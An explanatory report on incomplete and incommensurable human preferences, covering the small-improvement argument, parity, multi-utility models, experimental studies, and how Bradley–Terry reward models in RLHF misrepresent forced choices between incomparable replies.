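# Eliciting incomplete and incommensurable human preferences for value learning

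## What are incomplete, incommensurable and unstable preferences?

A person's preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Economists usually assume that preferences are complete. Preferences are *incomplete* if, for some pairs of options, the person neither prefers one nor is indifferent. For example, someone choosing between a career in law and a career in music may not find either one better, but may also deny that they are equally good.

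Incomplete preferences matter for *value learning*, which uses evidence about people, rather than hand-written goals, to teach AI systems what people want. Much of that evidence consists of answers to the question "which of these two is better?" Someone may answer without having a settled preference. They may have no ranking of the two options, care about things that have no common unit, be about to change their mind, or know too little about the options. The recorded answer can be the same in each case.

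### Preference relations

Definitions usually start from *weak preference*, written x ≽ y, which means "x is at least as good as y, to this person". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences derives strict preference and indifference from it. Two options are incomparable when neither is weakly preferred to the other.

| Is x ≽ y? | Is y ≽ x? | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | the person prefers x (x ≻ y) |
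| no | yes | the person prefers y (y ≻ x) |
| yes | yes | the person is indifferent (x ∼ y) |
| no | no | x and y are incomparable |

*Completeness* is the assumption that for every pair of options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. *Transitivity* is the separate assumption that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. A person can have no view about many pairs and still have transitive preferences over the rest.

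The bottom two rows are easy to confuse because in both cases the person has no favourite. If two options are equally good to someone, any improvement to one, however small, makes it the preferred one, whereas incomparable options can stay incomparable after a small improvement. Philosophers use this to argue that preferences can have real gaps (the "small-improvement argument").

A lot of theory assumes that preferences are complete. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that someone whose preferences are complete and transitive, and meet two technical conditions (continuity and independence), ranks gambles as if by the expected value of a single utility function. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, note that economists often define "rationality" as completeness plus transitivity. They also quote von Neumann and Morgenstern conceding that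 it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither say which of two options they prefer nor call them equally desirable.

Whether preferences can be incomplete depends on what "prefer" means. If people by definition prefer whatever they choose, their preferences have no gaps, because someone made to choose between two options will take one. The economist Truman Bewley rejects this definition in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), remarking that it implies people always do what they want, even under threat of violence. Bewley proposes instead that preferences guide behaviour where they exist. Where they don't, the person still chooses, but not in pursuit of any goal, and an observer who infers a goal from the choice is mistaken. A forced answer can misreport what someone prefers only on this second view.

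### Candour and kindness

Suppose an AI system has drafted two replies to a writer who wants an opinion on a weak short story. Reply A is blunt. It scores 8 for candour and 3 for kindness, or (8, 3) for short. Reply B is gentle and evasive, and scores (3, 8). The person judging them cares about both qualities but has no exact rate of exchange between them. Any weight w on candour from 0.3 to 0.7 seems acceptable, with the remaining 1 − w going to kindness. At a given weight, the value of a reply is

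w × candour + (1 − w) × kindness

which comes to 3 + 5w for A and 8 − 5w for B. Now add A+, a slightly better version of A that scores (8.5, 3.5).

| Weight on candour | A = (8, 3) | B = (3, 8) | A+ = (8.5, 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 |

Suppose the person prefers one reply to another only if it ranks higher at every acceptable weight. They then prefer neither A nor B, because A ranks higher when w is above 0.5 and lower when w is below 0.5. They aren't indifferent either, because the two replies tie only at w = 0.5, so A and B are incomparable.

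A+ is worth half a point more than A at every weight, so the person prefers A+ to A. But B is still ahead of A+ at any weight below 0.45, so A+ and B are incomparable too. This shows that A and B were not equally good, because A+ would then have beaten B. If A's two scores rose by equal amounts, each would have to rise by more than two points for A to beat B at every acceptable weight.

For someone whose weight is exactly 0.5, A and B are equally good, so the extra half point makes A+ better than B.

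The example simplifies real life by assuming that someone can score candour and kindness reliably and that the range of acceptable weights has exact endpoints. Hardly anyone could explain why a weight of 0.3 is acceptable and 0.29 is not.

### Many utility functions or many probabilities

Economists apply the example's treatment of weights more generally. In the traditional approach, as Hill (2016) describes it, the theorist drops completeness, keeps the other standard axioms, and replaces the model's single function or probability measure with a set of them. In the two classic versions, the set represents either the person's tastes or the person's beliefs.

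The version for tastes goes back to the game theorist Robert Aumann. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory without the assumption that any two alternatives are comparable. Nielsen and Rigotti summarise the idea like this:

x ≽ y if and only if E[u(x)] ≥ E[u(y)] for every u in U

Here U is a set of utility functions, and E[u(x)] is the expected utility of x when the probabilities are known. The person prefers x only if all the functions in U rank it at least as high as y and at least one ranks it higher. If the functions split, x and y are incomparable. If U has a single member, the ordinary theory comes back. The candour example has this form, with one utility function for each weight from 0.3 to 0.7. (Because the values change in a straight line as w changes, it is enough to check the two ends.)

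Crediting Aumann with that formula slightly overstates his 1962 result. According to *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025), he showed that there is a single utility function compatible with the incomplete preference "in a weak sense". Whenever the person prefers x to y, the function gives x the higher value, but a higher value does not always mean the person has a preference. For example, the function for w = 0.5 correctly ranks A+ above A, but it also ranks A+ above B, where the person has no preference, and scores A and B as equal, which they are not. No one could tell from the function alone which of its rankings are the person's. In a correction published under the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the 1962 theorems was false as stated, though true when a finite number of linear functions define the ordering, as the functions at 0.3 and 0.7 do here. Nielsen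 and Rigotti credit later authors, including Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), with extending and clarifying the approach.

Bewley's version, which first circulated in 1986, keeps one utility function and puts the set in the beliefs. It builds on a distinction drawn by the economist Frank Knight between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not:

x ≻ y if and only if E_π[u(x)] > E_π[u(y)] for every π in Π

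Π is a set of probability distributions over the possible states of the world, and the person prefers x only if x has the higher expected utility under all of them.

Suppose the person now cares only about how much the reply helps the writer, but doesn't know what sort of writer it is. A thick-skinned writer would get 8 units of help from A and 3 from B, while a fragile writer would get 3 from A and 8 from B. The person will say only that the probability that the writer is thick-skinned lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The figures in the table above stay the same, with probabilities in place of weights, so A and B are again incomparable, as are A+ and B.

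The remedy differs. Here the person might settle the choice by finding out more about the writer, but no fact about the writer will tell the person in the original example how much candour is worth. Nielsen and Rigotti give the example of someone who cannot choose between two insurance policies because they are unsure how likely they are to fall ill or how much risk they can tolerate. Better information helps only with the likelihood of illness. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, call the two conditions indecisiveness in beliefs and indecisiveness in tastes. A person can have both at once, and for that case Nielsen and Rigotti cite a model by Galaabaatar and Karni in which x must do at least as well as y under every combination of a utility function and a probability distribution.

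None of this predicts what the person will do when members of the set disagree about which option is better. Bewley acknowledges that the theory can identify the *undominated* options, meaning the person prefers no other available option to them, but can't choose among them. If only A and B are available, both are undominated. If A+ is also available, A is dominated, leaving A+ and B. Bewley therefore adds a separate assumption, inertia, under which people stay with the status quo unless they prefer the alternative.

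### Incommensurable values and incomparable options

The Pythagoreans used "incommensurable" for the side and diagonal of a square, whose lengths are not in any ratio of whole numbers, and Aristotle applied the word to values. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, finds that philosophers have used it for five different ideas: that two values can't both be fully realised, that they don't reduce to a single deeper value, that one trumps the other, that gains in one can't make up for losses in the other, and that they have no common unit of measurement. Chang argues for reserving the word for the last. In that sense, pleasure and fairness are incommensurable if there is no scale on which fairness could be worth, say, 20 units more than pleasure.

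*Incomparability* is a failure to rank, and it applies most naturally to the options that carry the values. Chang's main point is that people are wrong to infer, from values having no common unit, that the options can't be compared. Take a third reply, D, with scores of (3, 4). D is kinder than A, and the person has no fixed rate for trading candour against kindness. Yet A beats D at every weight from 0.3 (4.5 against 3.7) to 0.7 (6.5 against 3.3), so a rough idea of the rate is enough to rank them. Chang also mentions this possibility, calling it an "imprecise" unit. If the person had no idea of the rate, so that any weight from 0 to 1 was acceptable, A and D would be incomparable as well, and the person could rank one reply above another only when it was at least as good on both scores.

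Incomparability also does not require incommensurable values. In the example where the writer could be thick-skinned or fragile, everything was measured in one unit, help to the writer, and the incomparability came entirely from the probabilities.

A comparison also has to be made in some respect, which Chang calls the *covering consideration*. Two careers may be incomparable with respect to well-being even though one is plainly better for economic security. A is better than B with respect to candour and worse with respect to kindness, and only the overall comparison fails. This affects how to word a question, because someone told only to pick "the better reply" has to supply the covering consideration, and two people who supply different ones are answering different questions.

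Philosophers use these terms in different ways. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies "incommensurable" to the options themselves, when neither is better and they are not equally good. It reserves "incomparable" for pairs that stand in no positive value relation. These definitions allow for Chang's view that some incommensurable options are comparable and stand in a fourth relation, *parity*, which is distinct from being better, worse or equally good.

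### Changes of mind and missing knowledge

An *unstable* preference is one whose expression changes with time, wording or context while the options stay the same. The psychologist Amos Tversky observed in 1969 that people who face the same choice repeatedly often pick x on some occasions and y on others, with no sign that their tastes have changed. Other shifts are more systematic. People tend to favour one programme when they choose between two, but the other when they state what cost would make the two equally attractive. Their preferences also tend to shift when the same outcomes are described as lives saved instead of deaths.

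Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, treat all this as evidence of incompleteness. Under their definition, a person prefers a to b only if the attraction to a lasts over a reasonable span of time and survives irrelevant changes of context. This definition is defensible and testable, but it merges incompleteness with instability, and each can occur without the other. Someone whose weight on candour is 0.45 on Monday and 0.55 on Thursday has an unstable preference, but it is complete on both days, for B and then for A. Someone else may have no preference between A and B, yet look stable because they pick A every time, simply because A is always on the left.

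Ignorance can also look like a gap in someone's preferences. The person may lack facts about the options, as when they know too little about the writer, or the researcher may know too little about the person. Cailloux and Destercke describe "robust" methods that start from every preference model compatible with what someone has said so far, and call a *necessarily* preferred to b if a is at least as good in all of those models. Suppose a person weighs candour at exactly 0.6 and so plainly prefers A (6.0 against 5.0), but a researcher has learned only that the weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. The researcher's calculations will be the same as for the person with a real gap, and neither A nor B will be necessarily preferred. A few more questions would resolve this case, but they would not close the gap for someone who truly accepts the whole range, although that person might well answer them.

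### From comparisons to a reward model

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called the reward. Designers find it hard to write down a reward for something like a good conversation, so *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) learns the reward from people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of RLHF to work in 2011 that inferred an objective from comparisons between pairs of behaviours. Developers of language models use RLHF mostly for matters with no answer key, such as tone or which of two poems is better. For mathematics and code, they can often check the answer directly.

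In the standard procedure, a language model produces two outputs for the same prompt, and a person, called the annotator, marks one as better. Developers collect many of these judgements and use them to train a *reward model*, which scores outputs. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model, but the best known of them, direct preference optimisation, starts from the same formula relating comparisons to scores.

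That formula is the *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952. Sun, Shen and Ton note its long use in rating players and predicting results in board games and sports. If r(x) is the score of output x, then

P(the annotator chooses x over y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. If x and y have equal scores, the annotator is equally likely to choose either. If x scores 1 point higher, the annotator has a 73% chance of choosing it, and if x scores 3 points higher, about 95%. These probabilities depend only on differences, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs.

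This procedure makes three assumptions that bear on incomplete and unstable preferences. One is that everything the annotator cares about fits on a single scale. A reward model gives each response a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so its ranking is complete and transitive by construction. It must score A above, below or equal to B, and if it scores them equal, it must score A+, which is better than A, above B. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists what goes into this number: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's psychology and culture. Lambert adds that RLHF relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to justify a single score, although almost none of the theorem's conditions hold in practice.

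The procedure also assumes that every question has an answer. Lambert contrasts two answer scales used in practice. A five-point scale has "about the same" in the middle, while the eight-point scale for early versions of Anthropic's Claude had no midpoint, so annotators had to favour one output. Neither scale lets annotators say "I can't compare these", which is a different judgement from "about the same". Almost all developers reduce the answers to one chosen and one rejected output before training, whichever scale they use.

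The remaining assumption is that errors are only random noise. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance of each answer depends only on the gap between the two scores, so if annotators split evenly over a pair, its two outputs should have equal scores, whatever the reason for the split. Random mistakes average out as the data grow, but the shifts that Cailloux and Destercke review vary systematically with the wording of the question and the way the options appear. If annotators with no preference between two replies tend to pick the longer one, collecting more of their answers will only make the reward model's estimate of how much they favour length more precise.

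## Do hard comparisons show real gaps in preference?

A reward model ranks every pair of replies, which misrepresents a person only if their own preferences have gaps. A comparison may instead be hard because the person has a ranking but can't tell what it is, or because "better" is too vague to settle a close case. Philosophers have debated these possibilities since the 1970s, mostly through one argument.

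### The small-improvement argument

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hint of the small-improvement argument appears in Leonard Savage's 1954 work on decision theory. R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Philosophers usually cite Ronald de Sousa's 1974 version. In his original case, quoted in Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, a woman has no preference between her virtue and $1,000, but she prefers $1,500 to $1,000. If virtue and $1,000 were worth exactly the same to her, she would also have to prefer $1,500 to virtue, and she doesn't. De Sousa concludes that the alternatives are incomparable.

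Raz later applied the argument to a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, gave the argument its name and compared a legal career with a career in philosophy, then added $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. With the two replies in place of the careers, the premises are:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

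Premises 2 and 3 rule out equality, as in de Sousa's case, and premise 1 has already excluded the other two relations.

The person in the candour example satisfies all three premises because the example stipulates a range of acceptable weights. With a real person, we have only their answers, which could have other causes.

| Reading | How A and B stand | What goes wrong in the argument |
|---|---|---|
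| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but the person can't tell which | Premise 1 or premise 3 is false |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which relation holds | Premises 1 and 3 are not definitely true |
| Intransitivity | They are equally good | Something better than A need not be better than B |
| Rough equality or parity | They are comparable in some further way | Nothing, but incomparability doesn't follow |
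| Incomparability | They can't be compared | Nothing |

### Ignorance

The legal scholar Donald Regan defends the epistemic view, on which there is always a true ranking. If the person's real weight on candour is 0.4, B is better (6 against 5) and premise 1 is false. If it is exactly 0.5, A and B tie, A+ beats B, and premise 3 is false. On this view, someone who can't work out their own weight should say only that they are unsure.

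Chang's reply starts from a case where ignorance seems unlikely. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judge that neither tastes better than the other. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. You have all the relevant facts, and you are the authority on what tastes better to you. Jeff McMahan objected that your memory of the coffee may fade before you finish the tea, so Chang also offers a choice between two dresses hanging side by side.

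In an example outside personal taste, Chang imagines a hiring committee that has studied two philosophers' work at length and concludes that neither shows more talent. The members believe they have positive evidence for this and haven't merely failed to find a winner. Those who side with Regan in thinking this belief is mistaken have to explain why careful people so often hold beliefs like it.

Another version of the argument doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of a particular pair. With a high enough salary, a legal career is clearly better than the career in philosophy, and with a low enough salary it is clearly worse. If a difference of one dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one, then at some salary in between, the legal career is neither better nor worse. The two careers can't be equal at that salary. If they were, fifty cents more would make the legal career better and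 fifty cents less would make it worse, and those two salaries are only a dollar apart.

The coffee case is the most useful of these for value learning, because value learning is about what people prefer, and people usually know more about their preferences than about which career is really better. They can still be wrong about their preferences, especially for options they have never tried.

### Vagueness

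Several philosophers, including John Broome and Johan Gustafsson, think that hard comparisons are borderline cases of "better", just as some men are borderline cases of "bald" even when we know how many hairs they have. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, argues that the argument in the title can't distinguish incomparability from this sort of indeterminacy.

On a common theory of vagueness, a statement is true if it holds under every reasonable way of making its words precise. Suppose that each weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is a reasonable way of making "better reply" precise. "A is better than B" is then neither true nor false, because it holds at some of these weights and not at others. But at every weight A is better, worse or equal, so it is true that one of the three relations holds. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, points out that A+ can be definitely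 better than A while it is indeterminate whether A and B are equally good and whether A+ is better than B. Without a definite premise 3, the argument can't rule out equality.

Broome goes further and argues that vagueness rules out incomparability. His "collapsing principle" says that if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. If A and B are incomparable and we improve A until it is clearly better than B, there will surely be a vague stretch on the way, where it is indeterminate whether the improved A is better but definitely false that B is. By Broome's principle, the improved A is then better, which contradicts the assumption that this was indeterminate.

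The candour example casts doubt on the principle. If A's two scores each rise by two points, the improved A ties with B at a weight of 0.3 and beats it at every higher weight. The lower limit of the acceptable range could be vague, somewhere between 0.28 and 0.32. With a limit of 0.32 the improved A is better than B, and with a limit of 0.28 the two are incomparable. No limit in that range makes B better. So it is indeterminate whether the improved A is better and definitely false that B is, and nothing seems wrong with accepting both. Rabinowicz also rejects the principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites counterexamples by Carlson, Elson and Gustafsson.

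Chang has a different reason for thinking that hard cases aren't borderline cases. If Jack has to sort a borderline man as "bald" or "not bald", he may as well flip a coin, and if Jill sorts the man the other way, they don't really disagree. But if they have to decide whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, a coin flip seems out of place, and they could argue about any disagreement.

Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, asked participants to name two drinks, two events or two courses of study for which they couldn't say that either was better, and asked whether a coin flip was an appropriate way to choose between them. Among those who still had no favourite after a 5% discount on one option, 11 of 21 thought it was appropriate for the drinks, 11 of 14 for the events and 15 of 29 for the courses. The shares did not differ significantly among people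 who did have a favourite after the discount. The importance of the choice made more difference, with 75% accepting a coin flip to choose which of two countries to live in for a year and 50% accepting one for 25 years.

This makes it risky to infer the nature of a hard choice from whether someone is willing to toss a coin. It doesn't refute Chang's argument, which is about what could settle whether a comparison is true. Chang allows that practical pressure can make an arbitrary decision appropriate.

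### Rough equality and parity

All three premises might be true without A and B being incomparable. Derek Parfit imagined two poets and a novelist competing for a literary prize. Neither the first poet nor the novelist is better than the other, and the second poet is slightly better than the first but not better than the novelist. Parfit called the first poet and the novelist *roughly equal*, and later wrote that the imprecision in such comparisons would remain even if we knew all the facts. James Griffin held a similar view.

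Parfit proposes a looser form of equality, while Chang proposes parity as a fourth relation. Her main evidence is the *chaining argument*. Suppose Mozart and Michelangelo are not equally creative, and neither is more creative than the other. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless sculptor, Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang finds it hard to believe that a small change in one respect could make two comparable people incomparable. If it can't, Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on to Michelangelo. Since none of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, a fourth relation must hold.

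The two replies can be put through the same steps by keeping A's kindness at 3 and lowering its candour from 8. At (5.1, 3), A is worse than B at every acceptable weight, so the two are comparable. At (5.2, 3), just 0.1 higher in candour, A is slightly better than B when the weight is 0.7 (4.54 against 4.50), so the two are incomparable. Chang finds it hard to believe that a change this small could determine whether two options are comparable.

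Chang limits the principle to cases where no fixed rule generates the comparisons. Her example is the rule that one state of society is better than another only if someone is better off and no one is worse off. Under this rule, well-being levels of (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable, but one extra unit for the first person in the second state makes it (10, 10), which is better than the first state. The rule in the candour example also has a sharp cut-off, though it allows gains in one quality to make up for losses in the other.

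Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chaining argument fails whether the cut-off for comparability is sharp or vague. If it is vague, the argument resembles the old paradox in which one more pound never makes a poor man rich, so no one is rich. Chang's principle that one small step can't matter would seem just as compelling if "comparable" were merely vague. If the cut-off is sharp, the principle denies that it exists, and a believer in incomparability has no reason to accept the principle. Elson acknowledges that this does not disprove parity, but it does mean that the chaining argument gives little reason to prefer parity to incomparability, the conclusion Raz and de Sousa reached.

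### Transitivity and the two-sided test

All these readings assume transitivity, so that if A+ is better than A, and A and B are equally good, then A+ is better than B. Raleigh shows that the same premises can be used against transitivity instead. If preferences are complete, premise 1 makes A and B equally good, and premises 2 and 3 then supply a counterexample to transitivity. The three premises therefore show that completeness and transitivity can't both hold, and we need a separate argument to decide which to give up. Raleigh has a weak intuition that transitivity is more central to rational choice, and quotes Aumann calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. Regan would keep both and deny that a fully rational person could accept all three premises.

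Defining indifference so that any improvement breaks it doesn't solve the problem, because a person with a complete ranking may fail to notice small differences. For example, someone might put a weight of exactly 0.48 on candour but only be able to tell two replies apart if their values differ by more than 0.4.

| Reply | Scores | Value at 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 3) | 5.4 |
| B | (3, 8) | 5.6 |
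| A+ | (8.5, 3.5) | 5.9 |
| B+ | (3.5, 8.5) | 6.1 |

This person sees no difference between A and B (0.2), prefers A+ to A (0.5), and sees no difference between A+ and B (0.3). The small-improvement argument relies on these three answers, yet this person has a single scale and no gap in preference.

Improving B as well exposes the problem. B+ beats A by 0.7, a difference the person notices. Someone whose weights range from 0.3 to 0.7 would prefer neither, because B+ is ahead of A only at weights below 0.55. So the two-sided test requires four answers: A+ beats A, B+ beats B, A+ does not beat B, and B+ does not beat A.

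No single scale with a constant threshold can produce all four. Let u be the value on that scale, and suppose the person prefers x to y only when u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than d. The first two answers require

u(A+) − u(A) > d and u(B+) − u(B) > d

and adding these gives

[u(A+) + u(B+)] − [u(A) + u(B)] > 2d.

The last two answers require

u(A+) − u(B) ≤ d and u(B+) − u(A) ≤ d

and adding these gives

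[u(A+) + u(B+)] − [u(A) + u(B)] ≤ 2d.

The same quantity would have to be both above 2d and no more than 2d.

Letting the threshold vary from option to option doesn't help. Suppose that beating A takes a margin of more than t(A), and beating B a margin of more than t(B). The four answers would then require

u(A+) > u(A) + t(A) ≥ u(B+) > u(B) + t(B) ≥ u(A+)

so u(A+) would have to be greater than itself.

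A person may give all four answers without having a gap in preference if they find it easier to compare two drafts of the same reply than a blunt reply with a gentle one. This would happen if the person with a weight of 0.48 could notice a difference of 0.4 between similar replies but needed a difference of 1 to notice it between dissimilar ones. The two-sided test therefore rules out general insensitivity to small differences, but not a special difficulty in comparing unlike things, which is what defenders of the epistemic view usually have in mind. Careless answers can also produce the pattern by chance if each question comes up only once.

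### What people answer

Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, tested the premises on people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One group imagined choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and an artist. They could answer that the first was better, worse, or "neither better nor worse" than the second. They then compared being a lawyer with two additional holidays to being an artist, and finally compared being a lawyer with the two holidays to being a lawyer without them. Another group answered similar questions about working as a lawyer at two New York firms.

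Of the 42 people who had no favourite between law and art, 33 (79%) still had none after the law option gained two holidays. Among those with no favourite between two law firms, only 10% still had none after the same improvement, and 85% chose the firm with the added holidays. A second study compared going out with friends once a week with doing sport once a week, and added one dollar to one option. Of those with no favourite, 60% still had none after the dollar was added, while 77% of those with no favourite between two fitness clubs chose the club that came with the dollar. Messerli and Reuter argue that uncertainty about the future can't explain both results, because people know well enough what an evening with friends is like.

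Most of those who were unmoved also accepted premise 2, that the improved option was better than the original. In the career study 20 of 33 did (61%, not significantly more than half), and in the leisure study 71% did. Messerli and Reuter describe these people as violating transitivity. The condition they break is *negative transitivity*: if A+ is not better than B, and B is not better than A, then A+ is not better than A. Anyone with gaps in their preferences can break that condition while keeping transitivity as this report has defined it, as the person in the candour example does. The percentages also leave out everyone who had a favourite to begin with. Only 20 of the 99 people who compared law with art gave the full pattern of answers. (Laboratory studies that measure incompleteness in other ways come later.)

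Messerli and Reuter asked 155 people to compare careers in law and architecture, to test whether the options were truly incomparable. The 71 who had no favourite said how many extra days of holiday, from 0 to 21, would make them choose one of the careers, and rated how important holidays were to them. Messerli and Reuter reasoned that if the careers were strictly incomparable, people would be choosing on the holidays alone, so those who valued holidays more should need fewer. If the careers were roughly equal, the number should depend mostly on how rough the comparison was. People asked for 9.1 days on average, and the number barely correlated with how important holidays were to them (r = −0.07). Messerli and Reuter take this as support for rough equality or parity, but note that they tested only one hard case and that others might involve true incomparability.

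The result is weak evidence for that conclusion. Someone who finds two careers roughly equal also needs enough holidays to tip the balance, and the more they value each day, the fewer they should need. We should therefore expect a negative correlation on either view, and its absence may only mean that the importance ratings were a poor measure. Messerli and Reuter also define strict incomparability so that no improvement could make the options comparable. This is much stronger than the ordinary definition, under which a large enough improvement can settle the matter, as it does in the candour example. The scale also gave participants no way to answer that no number of holidays would be enough.

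In their later experiments, Reuter and Messerli found less support for premise 2. Among people who were unmoved by the 5% discount, only 6 of 21 said the discounted drink was better than the same drink at full price. The corresponding figures were 3 of 14 for events and 17 of 29 for courses of study. When participants compared countries with and without an extra dollar a week, 13 of 39 preferred having the extra dollar for a one-year stay and 22 of 42 for a 25-year stay, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). Reuter and Messerli conclude that most people violate transitivity only when the choice is important.

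But when Reuter and Messerli asked a separate group only the last question, between 85% and 91% preferred the discounted option. They suggest that the first group kept dismissing the discount because they had just dismissed it as too small to settle a hard choice. Researchers using the small-improvement test should therefore ask people to compare A+ and A well away from the hard comparison.

None of these experiments asked the same person about improvements to both options, so a general insensitivity to small differences could explain some of the answers. The experiments still show that many people treat a choice between law and art differently from a choice between two law firms, and a model that records both as ties won't capture that difference.

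### What a learner should do with each reading

If the epistemic view is right, a single score for each reply is the correct format, and the scores are just not known yet. The learner should keep its estimates uncertain and query the person again once they have more facts or have had time to think. A hesitant answer now may still provide some information about the true ranking.

If "better" is vague, waiting won't help. The learner should represent the whole range of reasonable weights. It may have to pick a weight to act, but 0.5 would be its own choice rather than something it learned about the person.

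If the options are roughly equal, on a par or incomparable, the learner should record a gap rather than a tie. All three relations produce the same answers to every question about A, B and their improved versions, so a learner can't use these comparisons to identify which relation holds. What the learner should do next may still depend on which one it is. Chang thinks that a choice can be justified only between comparable options. In later work, which Reuter and Messerli discuss, she also holds that people can settle a hard choice by committing themselves to one option. That would be a reason to let the person decide.

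A learner can start without deciding whether hard comparisons reflect ignorance, vagueness or a real gap in preference, because the same set of weights can represent all three. These explanations differ mainly in whether the set should shrink as the person learns more. If it stays wide after the person has all the relevant facts, ignorance of those facts is no longer a good explanation. If it shrinks, the person may have discovered a ranking they already had or only just formed one.

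## What does a reward model learn when people are forced to choose?

A Bradley–Terry reward model gives each reply a single score, so it cannot represent a range of acceptable weights. The meaning of the scores depends on how people answer when they have no preference but must name a winner.

A simple assumption is that, for each question, the person in the candour example draws a new weight uniformly at random between 0.3 and 0.7 and chooses the reply that scores higher with that weight.

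### Fitting scores to forced answers

Reply A (8, 3) beats reply B (3, 8) whenever the weight on candour is above 0.5, so it wins half the time. A+ (8.5, 3.5) beats B whenever the weight is above 0.45, so its win rate is (0.7 − 0.45) / 0.4 = 62.5%. A+ beats A at every weight.

Suppose a developer asks all three questions equally often, collects a very large number of answers and fits a Bradley–Terry model. At the best fit, the derivative of the training objective with respect to each reply's score is zero, so each reply's predicted win rates must have the same sum as its actual win rates.

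σ(r(A+) − r(B)) + σ(r(A+) − r(A)) = 0.625 + 1

σ(r(B) − r(A+)) + σ(r(B) − r(A)) = 0.375 + 0.5

σ(r(A) − r(A+)) + σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0 + 0.5

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces equations of this kind to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, before Bradley and Terry rediscovered them. With r(B) set to 0, the solution is r(A+) ≈ 1.20 and r(A) ≈ −0.59.

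| Question | The person's answers | The model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or B? | A+ in 62.5% | A+ in 77% |
| A+ or A? | A+ in 100% | A+ in 86% |
| B or A? | B in 50% | B in 64% |

Every prediction is off by about 14 percentage points. More answers won't help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

The scores also put A+ above B and B above A, although this person's only preference is for A+ over A. B scores higher than A because the person chooses A+ over A every time but chooses A+ over B only 62.5% of the time. The direct comparison between A and B can't explain the gap, since it is an even split.

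*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this. When every pair is equally likely to be compared, Bradley–Terry scores rank the options by their *Borda count*, the average rate at which each one beats the others. The fitting equations set each option's predicted wins equal to its actual wins. Predicted wins rise with the score, so an option that wins more often gets a higher score. Here the average win rates are 81% for A+, 44% for B and 25% for A.

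If the developer replaces A+ with B+ (3.5, 8.5), the improved version of B, the scores are mirrored and A scores 0.59 above B. If the developer includes both improved replies, A and B tie. The person's attitude to A and B is the same in all three cases.

### When the Bradley–Terry model fits

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of choosing A+ over A equal the odds of choosing A+ over B multiplied by the odds of choosing B over A. The person chooses A+ over B 62.5% of the time, which is odds of 5 to 3, and chooses B over A half the time, which is even odds. They should therefore choose A+ over A 62.5% of the time, but they choose it every time, so no set of scores can reproduce all three rates.

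Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that this is the whole test. The model fits if and only if there is a positive number h for each output such that, for every pair in the data,

odds of x over y = h(x) / h(y)

They also connect the test to how developers collect data. If the chosen and rejected outputs for a given prompt are drawn independently from separate sources, the Bradley–Terry model automatically fits, and an output's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the chosen outputs to its frequency among the rejected ones. Conversely, whenever the model fits, some data set built this way has the same choice probabilities.

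Replies A+ and A are nothing like this, because A+ is an edited version of A. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may not fit when the chosen output was made by editing the rejected one. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use small improvements to look for gaps in preference, because that method depends on edited pairs.

Training produces scores even when none fit the true choice rates exactly. Pukdee and colleagues show that these scores minimise the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another) between the true choice rates and the predicted ones. The average weights each pair by its share of the data.

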